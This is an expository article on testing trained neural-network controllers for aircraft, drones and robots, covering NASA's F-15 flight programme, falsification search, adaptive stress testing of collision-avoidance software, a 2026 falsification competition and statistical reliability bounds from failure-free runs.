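# Black-box and statistical testing of trained controllers, and what it cannot guarantee about stability and coverage

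## Controllers that are trained first and then fixed

An offline adaptive system is one whose internal numbers are set by training before use and don't change in operation. A trained controller is an offline adaptive system that steers a physical process, such as an aircraft, a drone or a walking robot. Many trained controllers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from many simple weighted sums. The weights in those sums are the numbers that training sets.

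Engineers check most of these controllers from outside, by running them on many cases, counting how often they behave as intended, and drawing statistical conclusions from the count. Good results are evidence of how a controller will behave in conditions like those tested. They do not by themselves prove that the machine will settle from every starting point, or that the tests covered enough of the conditions it will face in use.

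### A network that levels the wings

Suppose a network is used only to return an aircraft to wings-level after a disturbance. The network is the *controller*, and the aircraft is the *plant*, the physical process under control. The plant's *state* is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines its future motion. Two numbers are enough here: the roll angle φ, which is the tilt of the wings in degrees, and the roll rate p, which is how fast the tilt changes. Many times a second, the controller reads φ and p and outputs a command u, the roll rate that the control surfaces should produce.

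The aircraft needs time to respond. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe the roll response they wanted from a NASA research aircraft as a simple lag, in which the roll rate approaches its commanded value with a time constant τ. The same form will do for the example:

dφ/dt = p,  dp/dt = (u − p)/τ

Suppose that τ is half a second and that the trained network roughly follows the rule u = −φ, one degree per second of correction for each degree of tilt. The equation of motion becomes φ″ + 2φ′ + 2φ = 0. From a tilt of 30 degrees and no roll rate, the solution is φ(t) = 30e⁻ᵗ(cos t + sin t). The tilt falls to 2 degrees in about two seconds, the wings swing 1.3 degrees past level just after three seconds, and the motion then dies away.

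The *closed loop* is the controller and plant connected so that each one's output feeds the other. A *test run* is one execution of the closed loop from a chosen start, under chosen disturbances, for a finite time. In this example, the run starts at a roll angle of 30 degrees, has no gusts, and lasts ten seconds. A *requirement* is a stated condition that a run can meet or violate. For example, this run meets the requirement that the roll angle stay within 2 degrees of level from the third second to the tenth.

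A closed-loop test is evidence about one network on one aircraft. If heavy tanks on the wing tips raise τ to two seconds, the equation becomes φ″ + 0.5φ′ + 0.5φ = 0, and just before five seconds the wings are 9 degrees past level. This run violates the requirement even though the network's weights have not changed.

### What freezing the weights changes

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces self-adjusting controllers in engineering to 1957, when Drenick and Shahbender defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. The early interest came largely from autopilot design, since fast aircraft meet a wide range of conditions and a controller with constant settings might work in only a small part of that range. The 1957 definition covers an *online adaptive system*,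 whose parameters keep changing while it operates, but not the wing-leveller in flight, whose parameters were fixed when training ended.

The controller is a function u = N(x; w), where x is the readings and w is the weights adjusted in training. In an offline system, engineers stop training at some w* and load a read-only copy, so every later command is N(x; w*). In an online system, a rule keeps changing w during operation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes give such a rule for their aircraft. Every 0.0125 seconds, the computer changes each weight by an amount that depends on the current error, the current input signals and a preset gain, with a damping term that limits the weights' growth. The same tilt can therefore produce different commands at different times in one flight.

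A frozen controller gives the same outputs for the same inputs, so a tester can work out the expected command beforehand, repeat a failed run, and compare the copy in the aircraft with the copy on the bench. These checks have to allow for some tolerance. Larson, Burken and colleagues note in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that their reference case could never match exactly on the flight hardware, because the data bus converted 64-bit numbers to 16 bits.

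Freezing the weights also means that test results still apply later, provided that nobody retrains the controller and the plant stays the same. An online system keeps adjusting its weights, so it may fly with weights that nobody has tested. To apply standard linear analysis to their online network, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes held its weights at the values recorded at the end of a flying task, which in effect turned it into an offline system.

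### The F-15 with two networks

That aircraft belonged to NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme, which flew both kinds of network. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) report in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* that at least ten aircraft had suffered major flight control failures over the previous thirty years, with more than 1,100 deaths. NASA and its partners, including Boeing, therefore wanted a control system that could cope with a jammed or missing control surface. Their test bed was a heavily modified F-15 with small extra surfaces (canards) ahead of the wing and no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces.

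The pre-trained network took in readings such as speed, altitude, angle of attack and the positions of the control surfaces. It returned stability and control derivatives, which measure effects such as how strongly a movement of the tail pitches the nose. The network did not steer the aircraft; a separate controller used the derivatives to compute its own settings. The network replaced large tables of wind-tunnel data. NASA's sample specification allowed a maximum error of 15 percent in any derivative and an average error below 5 percent, and it prohibited changes to the weights in operational use. According to the magazine Tech Briefs, the team first flew the network with its outputs going only to the instruments, and then connected it to the controller. These flights ended in April 1999.

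Williams reports in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that the team had mistakenly trained the network on aerodynamic data for square engine nozzles, while the aircraft had round ones. Nobody realised this until after the 1999 flights, although those flights had shown degraded handling in pitch. The error cannot have been obvious everywhere, since Tech Briefs lists "level-one" handling, the best grade, among the objectives attained. A frozen network repeats such an error on every flight. When the programme restarted in 2001, the team decided not to retrain the network and used the error to test the online network.

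The online network of that period, a dynamic cell structure, learned corrections to the pre-trained values. A separate program estimated the derivatives from sensor data during flight, subtracted the pre-trained values and passed the differences to the network, which ignored any estimate that failed a set of confidence tests. In the summer of 2003 the team flew this arrangement open loop, so the aircraft recorded the corrections and sent them to the ground but never passed them to the controller. During one 15-second manoeuvre, the first valid estimate came after about four seconds. The in-flight estimates changed one of the pitch derivatives by more than half. When Williams fed the corrections into a simulation, the predicted pitch handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1, but the open-loop flights could not test that prediction.

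A new design introduced closed-loop learning in 2006. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes three online networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, that added corrections to a conventional control law. The networks could adjust their gains in real time or run with the adjustment switched off. The flight software locked one half of the horizontal tail to imitate damage. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that with adaptation, pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft tended towards a rolling oscillation in which pilot and aircraft kept reacting to each other. The pilots' ratings did not consistently improve.

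Those ratings also depended on how well the pilot had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, which had nothing to do with the networks. With adaptation switched off, one pilot gave the locked tail a 6 for the approach to the formation on his first attempt and a 3 on a later date, on a scale where lower is better. The pilot is part of the control loop, so the loop can change even when the software is fixed.

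The 2006 system's safety depended more on limiting its online networks than on knowing what they would do. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) reports that the project's attempt at a mathematical stability proof was inconclusive and that the team relied on restricting the size of the network's signals. In simulation, Larson and colleagues inserted a sudden full pitch-up command from the network. The existing monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, too late to stop momentum from carrying the aircraft to about 10.5 g. A new limit on how fast the command could change held the peak to about 2.3 g.

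Mackall and colleagues wrote their report between the 1999 flights and the later flights with online networks. Their guidance concentrates on pre-trained networks because, with fixed weights, a tester can compute the expected output to within an acceptable error, so the traditional approach of test cases with expected results still applies. For networks that learn online, they offer only what was then known about a single type and leave the rest to research. An appendix warns, however, that no standard methods existed even for pre-trained networks.

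The separation lasted for at least some years. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration had still not certified any adaptive flight control system for the national airspace. His one exception was a technique called gain scheduling, which is hard to classify under the definition.

### Hard cases

In gain scheduling, engineers work out controller settings for each of a finite number of flight conditions and store them in a table. In flight, the computer looks up the settings that fit the current speed, altitude and configuration. The settings in use change during operation, and Jacklin calls the technique a partial form of adaptive control, but the table and the rule for choosing from it stay fixed. If speed, altitude and configuration count as inputs alongside the roll angle, the controller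 is one fixed function. It is an offline adaptive system if the stored settings were learned, and an ordinary fixed controller if engineers calculated them.

Jacklin explains that at any constant flight condition the controller is a classical non-adaptive one, which lets engineers check each set separately. These checks miss the change from one set to the next, because a run at constant speed never tests it. The method also needs a manageable list of conditions, so Jacklin rules it out for damaged aircraft, where the possible kinds of damage are endless.

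A controller that its makers retrain every month is best regarded as a series of offline systems, provided someone tests each new version before the machine depends on it. Each version is fixed while it is in use, and test results apply to the version that produced them. How much evidence they provide about the next version is a separate question. If new weights went into a working machine each month without testing, the controller would be a slow online system.

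The controllers that update fastest are clearly not fixed. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) describes a method for quadrotors, small aircraft with four rotors, that runs a round of training every five seconds during flight. The system records the aircraft's motion 50 times a second, uses this data to correct its model of the dynamics, and then retrains the controller in simulations based on that model. The controller's weights would therefore change at least once during a ten-second test run.

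The hardest case is a network with fixed weights and a memory. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) built a quadrotor controller with only 2,084 parameters. They sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors, trained a separate "teacher" network for each, and then trained a single "student" to imitate all the teachers. The student receives no input identifying the aircraft it is flying. Its middle layer feeds back into itself, so traces of recent commands and responses accumulate there and alter later commands. The researchers flew the same network on ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, and report that it adapts to an unfamiliar aircraft within milliseconds.

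With a memory h, the controller has two parts:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ; w*),  uₜ = G(hₜ; w*)

The weights w* are fixed, like those of the F-15's pre-trained network. That network had no internal loops, so its output depended only on its present inputs. This controller has memory, so the same reading can produce different commands depending on what came before. Its outputs are guaranteed to repeat only if the memory starts from the same value and the entire sequence of inputs since switch-on is the same.

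A controller's memory can also carry over from one test run to the next. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a controller for legged and wheeled robots whose memory persists across attempts, so a robot that falls at first can do better on a later try without retraining. The paper gives the example of a six-layer network that can draw on up to 896 past time steps, about 18 seconds. In simulation on TRON1, a two-legged robot that was not used in training, the average score for progress towards a goal (maximum 1) was 0.87 from a cold start and 0.96 after five seconds of prior movement, with the same weights in both cases.

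Under the definition used here, these are offline adaptive systems, because learning set their parameters before use and operation does not change them. However, the R and O in RAPTOR stand for "real-time" and "online", and Liu and colleagues list "online adaptation" among their keywords. Whichever label is used, evidence about a controller with memory stays valid until retraining, as it does for any frozen network, but the starting state of a test run must include the contents of the memory as well as the position and speed of the machine. A tester who always begins with an empty memory has not tested how the controller responds to a gust an hour into a flight.

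### Verification, validation and the black box

Engineers divide the checking of a controller into verification and validation. Mackall and colleagues give the customary definitions of verification as building the product right and validation as building the right product. Verifying the wing-leveller means showing that it meets its specification, for instance that its commands stay within the permitted error of the intended ones. Validating it means showing that a wing-leveller built to that specification does what the aircraft needs. The F-15's nozzles illustrate the difference, since a network can reproduce its training data almost perfectly and still describe the wrong aircraft. Usage varies in borderline cases. Jacklin counts testing the finished code against its requirements as validation, while Mackall and colleagues count testing a network against its specification as verification.

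Tests also differ in what the tester looks at. In a black-box test, the tester chooses inputs, observes outputs and compares them with the requirements, without looking inside the system. In a white-box test, the tester examines the system's internals and picks inputs to exercise particular paths through the code. Mackall and colleagues say that engineers used to regard neural networks as black boxes, and that NASA made white-box testing possible by dividing the network's code into modules.

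They add that code verification concerns the network's software and not its training, and this is a large restriction. The software of a simple feedforward network multiplies, adds and applies a fixed curve, following the same steps whatever the weights are. A white-box test can show that it does this arithmetic correctly, but not whether the weights make the wings come level. Testers mostly check that by running the closed loop.

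## How black-box testing of a controller works

A black-box test runs the closed loop many times and compares each run with a requirement. For the wing-leveller, the tester might start from roll angles of −60 to 60 degrees in steps of 10 and roll rates of −20 to 20 degrees per second in steps of 5, which makes 117 combinations. The tester must also choose the disturbances, such as gusts, sensor noise or extra weight on the wings. If a gust can have any of five strengths in each second of a ten-second run, each starting combination has 5¹⁰ possible gust histories, or nearly ten million. Nobody can run them all, so the results depend heavily on which cases the tester chooses.

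A simulator runs each case in small time steps. At every step, it puts the network's command into the equations of motion and computes the aircraft's state at the next step. At 80 steps a second, a ten-second run calls the network 800 times.

A *test oracle* is the rule or procedure for deciding whether a run passed. For the wing-leveller, a short program can check that the roll angle stayed within 2 degrees of level from the third second to the tenth. For the F-15's pre-trained network, the oracle was a table of expected outputs with a permitted error. If the requirement is good handling, the oracle may be a pilot with a rating scale.

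The deadline in the wing-leveller's requirement matters because it lets a finite run prove that the controller failed. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes safety properties, which require that a bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which require that a good event eventually happens. One recorded run can prove that a controller broke a safety property, but no finite run can prove that the wings will never come level, because they might do so a second after the recording stops.

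After simulation, testing moves to hardware. Mackall and colleagues describe four test beds for the F-15 work, from cheapest to most expensive: a batch simulation on an ordinary workstation, a simulator with some flight hardware, a simulator with the aircraft's redundant flight control computers, and the aircraft itself. Engineers used the cheapest test bed as much as possible and tested extensively at each level before moving up. The more expensive test beds could expose faults that a workstation cannot, such as a processor that runs too slowly or a bad connection between two computers.

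Flight tests come last, and there are few of them. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes flight testing for systems that tell pilots how to avoid nearby aircraft. During development, crews fly a small number of scripted encounters in which the aircraft can keep a safe distance throughout, so they don't fly the most dangerous ones. These flights are meant to improve the design, not to demonstrate that it meets its safety requirements. Airline pilots may then try a more mature system in ordinary operations. For ACAS Xa, a version of the newest collision-avoidance system, that evaluation lasted nine months and included flights across the United States.

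### NASA's checks for a pre-trained network

A tester can also check a network before connecting it to anything. The 2002 guide by Mackall and colleagues lists several such checks for a pre-trained network, starting with a comparison against test data not used in training.

The sample training table gives the values of one aerodynamic coefficient at Mach 0.2 and several angles of sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the nose from one side. The test set uses angles between those in the table. At 3.5 degrees, for example, the expected value is 0.00065, the average of the training values at 2 and 5 degrees (0.000371 and 0.00093). The other test values in the sample also lie almost exactly midway between the neighbouring training values. The comparison therefore measures how well the network estimates values between the table's entries, and would not have exposed the F-15's wrong nozzles.

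According to the guide, testers should also compare every output with its valid range. Designers can enforce a range by clipping, which replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit. Testers should then examine the clipped points and their surroundings. The F-15 specification also clipped inputs, treating any sideslip above 10 degrees as 10 degrees. At 15 degrees, the network would therefore have returned the coefficients for 10 degrees, which would have passed a range check.

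A network's output may not vary smoothly between training points. Testers look for gaps and sudden jumps by changing an input slightly and measuring how much the output changes. Mackall and colleagues recommend doing this along the whole boundary of the input range, or a sufficient sample of it, because testing only the corners and midpoints can miss a problem.

They also warn that a low mean squared error does not show that the network has learned adequately over the whole training envelope, the range of flight conditions the training is meant to cover. Suppose a network is wrong by 1 percent at 9,900 test points and by 40 percent at another 100. Its root-mean-square error is √[(9,900 × 1² + 100 × 40²)/10,000], or about 4.1 percent. This is within the 5 percent limit in NASA's sample specification, even though all 100 bad points might lie in a narrow band near the speed of sound, where the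 guide calls for extra accuracy. The network would exceed the specification's separate 15 percent limit on the largest error, but the test would show this only if it included points in that band.

Other checks on the list test the complete system. Engineers make each input fail in turn, measure the computer's timing under the worst load, and have pilots fly the aircraft throughout its flight envelope. Engineers need these tests because the effect of a 10 percent error in one coefficient depends on how the rest of the loop responds.

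### Turning a requirement into a number

A pass or fail verdict doesn't show how close a run came to failing. If an aircraft's altitude error must stay below 50 metres, a run in which the error peaks at 42 metres passes with a margin of 8 metres, and one in which it peaks at 53 metres fails with a margin of −3 metres. Engineers call this margin the *robustness value*.

*Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for writing requirements about quantities that change over time. Its basic statements have the form "this quantity is at least zero", and they can be combined with words such as "and", "or", "always" and "eventually". The robustness value of a combined statement is calculated from the values of its parts. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over the stated period, since one violation is enough to break the requirement,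 and "eventually" takes the largest.

The wing-leveller's requirement is an "always" statement, so its robustness value ρ is

ρ = min over 3 ≤ t ≤ 10 of (2 − |φ(t)|)

In the run from 30 degrees, the wings swing 1.3 degrees past level, so ρ is 0.7 degrees. With heavy tanks on the wing tips, they swing 9 degrees past level, and ρ is about −7 degrees.

The robustness value can be misleading when a requirement combines different units. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark for a car's automatic transmission. If the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. The robustness value is the larger of two quantities, peak engine speed minus 3,000 and 35 minus peak road speed. If the engine peaks at 3,200 and the car reaches 40, the quantities are 200 and −5, so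 the value is 200. A small change in road speed doesn't affect it, so a program that relies on this value to find a violation gets no information about road speed until the peak engine speed is almost down to 3,000.

### Looking for failures

Let x be the full sequence of disturbances in a run, and f(x) the path that the closed loop follows as a result. Let p(x) be the probability density of x, a measure of how likely that sequence is in use. Corso and colleagues define three tasks:

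- *Falsification*: find any x for which f(x) violates the requirement.
- *Most-likely failure analysis*: among all such x, find the one with the largest p(x).
- *Failure probability estimation*: calculate the probability that f(x) violates the requirement when x follows the distribution p.

The difference between the first two tasks matters because some failure is nearly always possible. A violent enough gust will roll any aircraft past its limit, so engineers learn little from simulating one. A series of moderate gusts with the same effect is more worrying because the aircraft is more likely to meet it. Estimating a failure probability also requires a realistic p, and usually a very large number of runs.

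Random search is the simplest method of falsification. The program draws a random sequence of disturbances, simulates the run and calculates its robustness value. It repeats this until it gets a negative value or uses up its budget of runs. The results of earlier runs don't affect later draws. If one sequence in 100,000 causes a violation, the search will need 100,000 runs on average to find one.

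Falsification by optimisation uses the margins from earlier runs to choose later ones. A typical search has these steps:

1. Describe the disturbance with a few numbers, such as one gust strength for each second.
2. Simulate a first sequence and calculate its robustness value ρ.
3. Change the numbers slightly, simulate again and calculate the new value ρ′.
4. Stop if ρ′ is negative. Otherwise, decide whether to continue from the new sequence or the old one, and return to step 3.

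In simulated annealing, one of the oldest of these methods, the program always accepts a new sequence if its margin ρ′ is smaller than the current margin ρ. If the new margin is larger, the program accepts the sequence with probability exp(−β(ρ′ − ρ)), where β controls how selective the search is. For example, if β is 1 and the margin grows from 8 metres to 9, the probability is 37 percent. Without these steps to larger margins, the search could get stuck at a sequence that has a smaller margin than its neighbours but causes no violation, and miss a violation elsewhere.

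When each simulation is slow, testers may prefer Bayesian optimisation. The program fits a statistical model that is quick to evaluate to the margins found so far, and uses it to predict which run is most worth simulating next. Other methods grow a tree of partial runs, extending it towards states that the closed loop has not yet visited. This saves work because many runs share the same opening seconds, but the simulator must be able to return to an earlier state or replay the run up to it.

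### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing trains an opponent to find the most likely failure of the system under test by choosing the disturbances it faces. The method is called adaptive because the opponent improves with practice, while the system under test stays fixed. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS collision-avoidance system that airliners carried. They looked for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

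The opponent receives a score at each step of a simulated encounter:

- log p(x | s) for each disturbance x that it chooses in state s;
- a fixed reward R if the encounter ends in a failure;
- −d if the encounter ends safely, where d is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

Adding the logarithms of the step probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a likelier chain of events scores higher. The reward R for a near collision has to be large enough that even an unlikely one outscores a safe encounter. Suppose one encounter ends with a miss of 600 feet, which counts as −600, and its logarithms add up to −20, for a total of −620. Another ends in a near collision after a very unlikely chain of events, and its logarithms add up to −700. If R were zero, the safe encounter would score higher and the opponent would select it. Setting R to 1,000 raises the near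 collision's score to 300, and the opponent then searches for likelier ways to cause one.

Lee and colleagues received the collision-avoidance software as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so they let the opponent control only the *seeds*, numbers that determine the output of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the team could replay any failure exactly.

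The opponent in this study was a search tree. Each branch stands for a sequence of seeds and carries the average score of the runs that passed through it. On each pass, the program moves down the tree by choosing the seed with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n)

where Q is the average score for that seed, N is the number of visits to the current point in the tree, n is the number of times the program has tried the seed there, and c is a constant. The square root favours seeds that the program has seldom tried. When the program leaves the known part of the tree, it adds a new branch, finishes the encounter with random seeds and updates the averages along the path. It adds new seeds only gradually, because otherwise the supply is so large that it would hardly ever try the same one twice. Other researchers have used a neural network as the opponent to test autonomous cars.

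The study covered encounters involving two or three aircraft. It also included a differential test, in which the program ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel simulations and looked for encounters that ended in a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. The team reported its findings to the ACAS X developers to guide the design and help them assess its risks. A tester could use the same method to look for failures in a retrained controller that the previous version did not have.

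Such a search returns the most likely failure it found. The tree search is guaranteed to approach the true optimum only as the number of passes grows without limit, and Lee and colleagues stopped most of their searches after a fixed number. Likelihood also depends on the disturbance model. If the model underestimates the probability of a certain pilot response, the search will rank failures involving that response too low.

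### The 2026 falsification competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that analyse models of physical systems under computer control. Khandait and colleagues report results for the eight falsification tools that took part in 2026 and for plain random search. The rules called for ten trials per requirement, normally with at most 1,500 simulations in each. An independent program then checked the submitted violations where it could.

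The table shows results for four methods on three of the requirements. Each entry gives the number of trials in which the method found a violation, then the mean number of simulations those trials needed. All the results are for inputs that change only at set times. CRLFal trains a second learner to cause violations. ForeSee combines tree search with optimisation and avoids the problem of mixed units. Part-X divides the input space into regions and concentrates on those that may contain violations. CRLFal was limited to 100 simulations and Part-X to 2,000.

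| Requirement | Random search | CRLFal | ForeSee | Part-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 10 (19) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (7) |
| Car speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (31) |
| The last two of five cars in a line keep regaining a safe gap | 0 | 8 (44) | 8 (523) | 0 |

Random search did better than ForeSee on the engine-speed requirement and found nothing on the other two. Khandait and colleagues name no winner.

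One benchmark uses a neural network to control the position of a levitating magnet. After the target position changes, the magnet must settle within a small tolerance of the new target. With the standard tolerance, the testing tool ForeSee found a violation in all ten trials, after 127 simulations on average. When the organisers raised the part of the tolerance that depends on the target from 3 to 4 percent, ForeSee found a violation in only five trials, after 809 simulations on average. GLLMPro, a new entrant that uses the language model GPT-5 to suggest inputs, found violations in all ten trials at both settings.

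GLLMPro also found a violation of the car-speed requirement with its first simulation in every trial. Its developers had left the original signal names, such as "throttle" and "brake", in the prompts, which made it easy to guess how to make the car go fast. The benchmark is also old, so GPT-5 may have seen it in training. Another tool, ATheNA, found no violation in ten trials, even though its developers had written a search rule for this requirement that favoured high throttle and little braking.

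The checking revealed disagreements between oracles. FalCAuN, one of the tools, samples signals only at intervals, and the independent checker did not confirm some of the violations FalCAuN reported as a result. In another case, a throttle setting had to stay below 61.2 degrees. The test inputs were just below the limit, but the results file rounded them to exactly 61.2, so the checker rejected them as invalid. Khandait and colleagues concluded that both the checker and the participants had been correct.

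### When a search finds nothing

Random search found no violation of the car-speed requirement in its ten trials, which totaled 15,000 simulations. CRLFal found a violation in every trial with at most 100 simulations, so a tester who had only the random search result might have wrongly concluded that the requirement always held. The strength of the evidence from a failed search depends on how likely that search was to find a violation if one existed, which testers usually do not know.

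Part-X tries to quantify the remaining risk by estimating the fraction of the input space that leads to violations, with a 95 percent confidence interval. For the requirement on the gap between the cars, it found no violation and gave an interval from 0 to 0, although CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in eight out of ten trials. Part-X also gave an interval from 0 to 0 for some requirements for which it had found violations in all ten trials. An interval from 0 to 0 therefore does not mean that there are no violations, though they may occupy a very small part of the input space.

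The way a tester describes the disturbances can also hide a failure. One transmission requirement is that the car must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When the throttle and brake signals varied smoothly, the Part-X tool found no violation in ten trials. When the signals changed in steps, it found a violation in every trial, after 13 simulations on average, and estimated that between 22 and 59 percent of the input space led to violations. The rules for the first set of trials also allowed sudden changes, but the smooth curves used in those trials could not produce them.

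No tool in the competition found a violation for one trained controller, a recurrent neural network with a memory like RAPTOR's. It regulates a steam condenser and must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th second to the 35th. The controller may always meet this requirement, or the tools may have been too weak to find a violation, and the results do not show which. Even a proof that no violation exists in the simulation would not show how closely the simulator matches a real condenser.

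Corso and colleagues write that when no failures appear, confidence in a system's safety grows with further sampling. This is reasonable, since a longer search has more chances to find a failure, but the tester still does not know how much confidence is justified. An optimiser uses the results of earlier runs to choose each new one, and it searches for failures instead of sampling the conditions the controller will meet in use. A thousand of its runs are therefore not a thousand independent samples of normal operation. To estimate a failure probability from runs without failures, the tester has to draw runs at random from the conditions of use, or know exactly how the selection of runs differed from such sampling and correct for the difference.

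## What passed tests show statistically

Suppose a tester draws starting states and gusts at random from the conditions the wing-leveller will meet in service, runs the closed loop 3,000 times and sees no failure. The failure probability may still be above zero, since a controller that fails on average once in 10,000 runs would pass this test about three times in four. A controller that fails on average once in 100 runs would almost certainly not pass. The result therefore rules out high failure probabilities but not low ones.

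### The bound from runs without failure

Let p be the probability that a single run fails. If the runs are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chances of another, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester finds the value of p at which this probability is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For any p above this value, passing all n tests would have been even less likely, so the tester concludes with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is no higher than this value. When n is large, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

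| Runs, all passed | Upper bound on the failure probability (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

The 95 percent confidence level means that a tester who uses this procedure on many controllers will state a false bound at most about one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular controller's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on how reliable the controller seemed likely to be before testing.

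The upper bound on the failure probability rises to about 4.7/n if one of the n runs fails, and to 6.3/n if two fail. One failure in 3,000 runs therefore gives a bound of about 0.16 percent. For a system that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate, T hours without failure give an upper bound of 3/T failures per hour.

### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours in civil airliners. The requirement's wording excludes software faults, but they think that level is reasonable for critical avionics. A system that just meets this level has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft is likely to carry many such systems.

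To support a failure rate of at most one per billion hours with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take 342 years.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long a system that only just met such a requirement would run before it failed. If the failure probability is one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, the mean time to failure is ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Even then, an estimate based on a single failure would have large statistical errors.

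Reliability growth models are meant to shorten testing by using data from repairs. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the fault and resume testing, then use the model to extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program from an earlier experiment, in which each repair cut the failure rate to roughly a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs a second, the requirement allows 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. The model predicted that the program would reach that rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

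Littlewood and Strigini saw similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so after repairs, most of the remaining faults cause failures only rarely.

A system needs much less testing if it acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time falls to 16 days if a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, and testers can't lower that rate to shorten the test.

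Another idea is to build several versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong output once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli put the probability of failure in one hour anywhere between zero and about 1 percent.

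Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would occur if the versions failed independently. For very reliable systems, a test without shared failures can't establish independence either. If versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no shared failures, and engineers who then assumed independence could overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. The same objection applies to three networks trained on the same data, since all three would have learned from the F-15's wrong nozzle data.

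Very reliable products exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence came from many copies in service. Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody could have demonstrated such reliability before the switches entered service.

One practical answer is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free demands would support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably impractical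 in many others. For avionics, Bishop accepts in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that the bound from prior testing is in practice not low enough.

### Miles without a death

The same arithmetic applies to cars, though the numbers are less extreme. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report, showing with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars match that rate takes 275 million miles without a failure. The same bound gives this figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would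 need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

The figure of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies during the test. If a self-driving fleet had the human fatality rate, about three people would die over that distance, and the demonstration would usually fail. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles in 2013, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches that rate.

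Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before autonomous cars went on sale. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) complained that they mention neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini in their RAND work. He quotes Phil Koopman, who called the work dated because researchers had since explored the limits of such calculations at length. Many of those limits arise because the formula holds only under certain conditions.

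### Tests that do not match use

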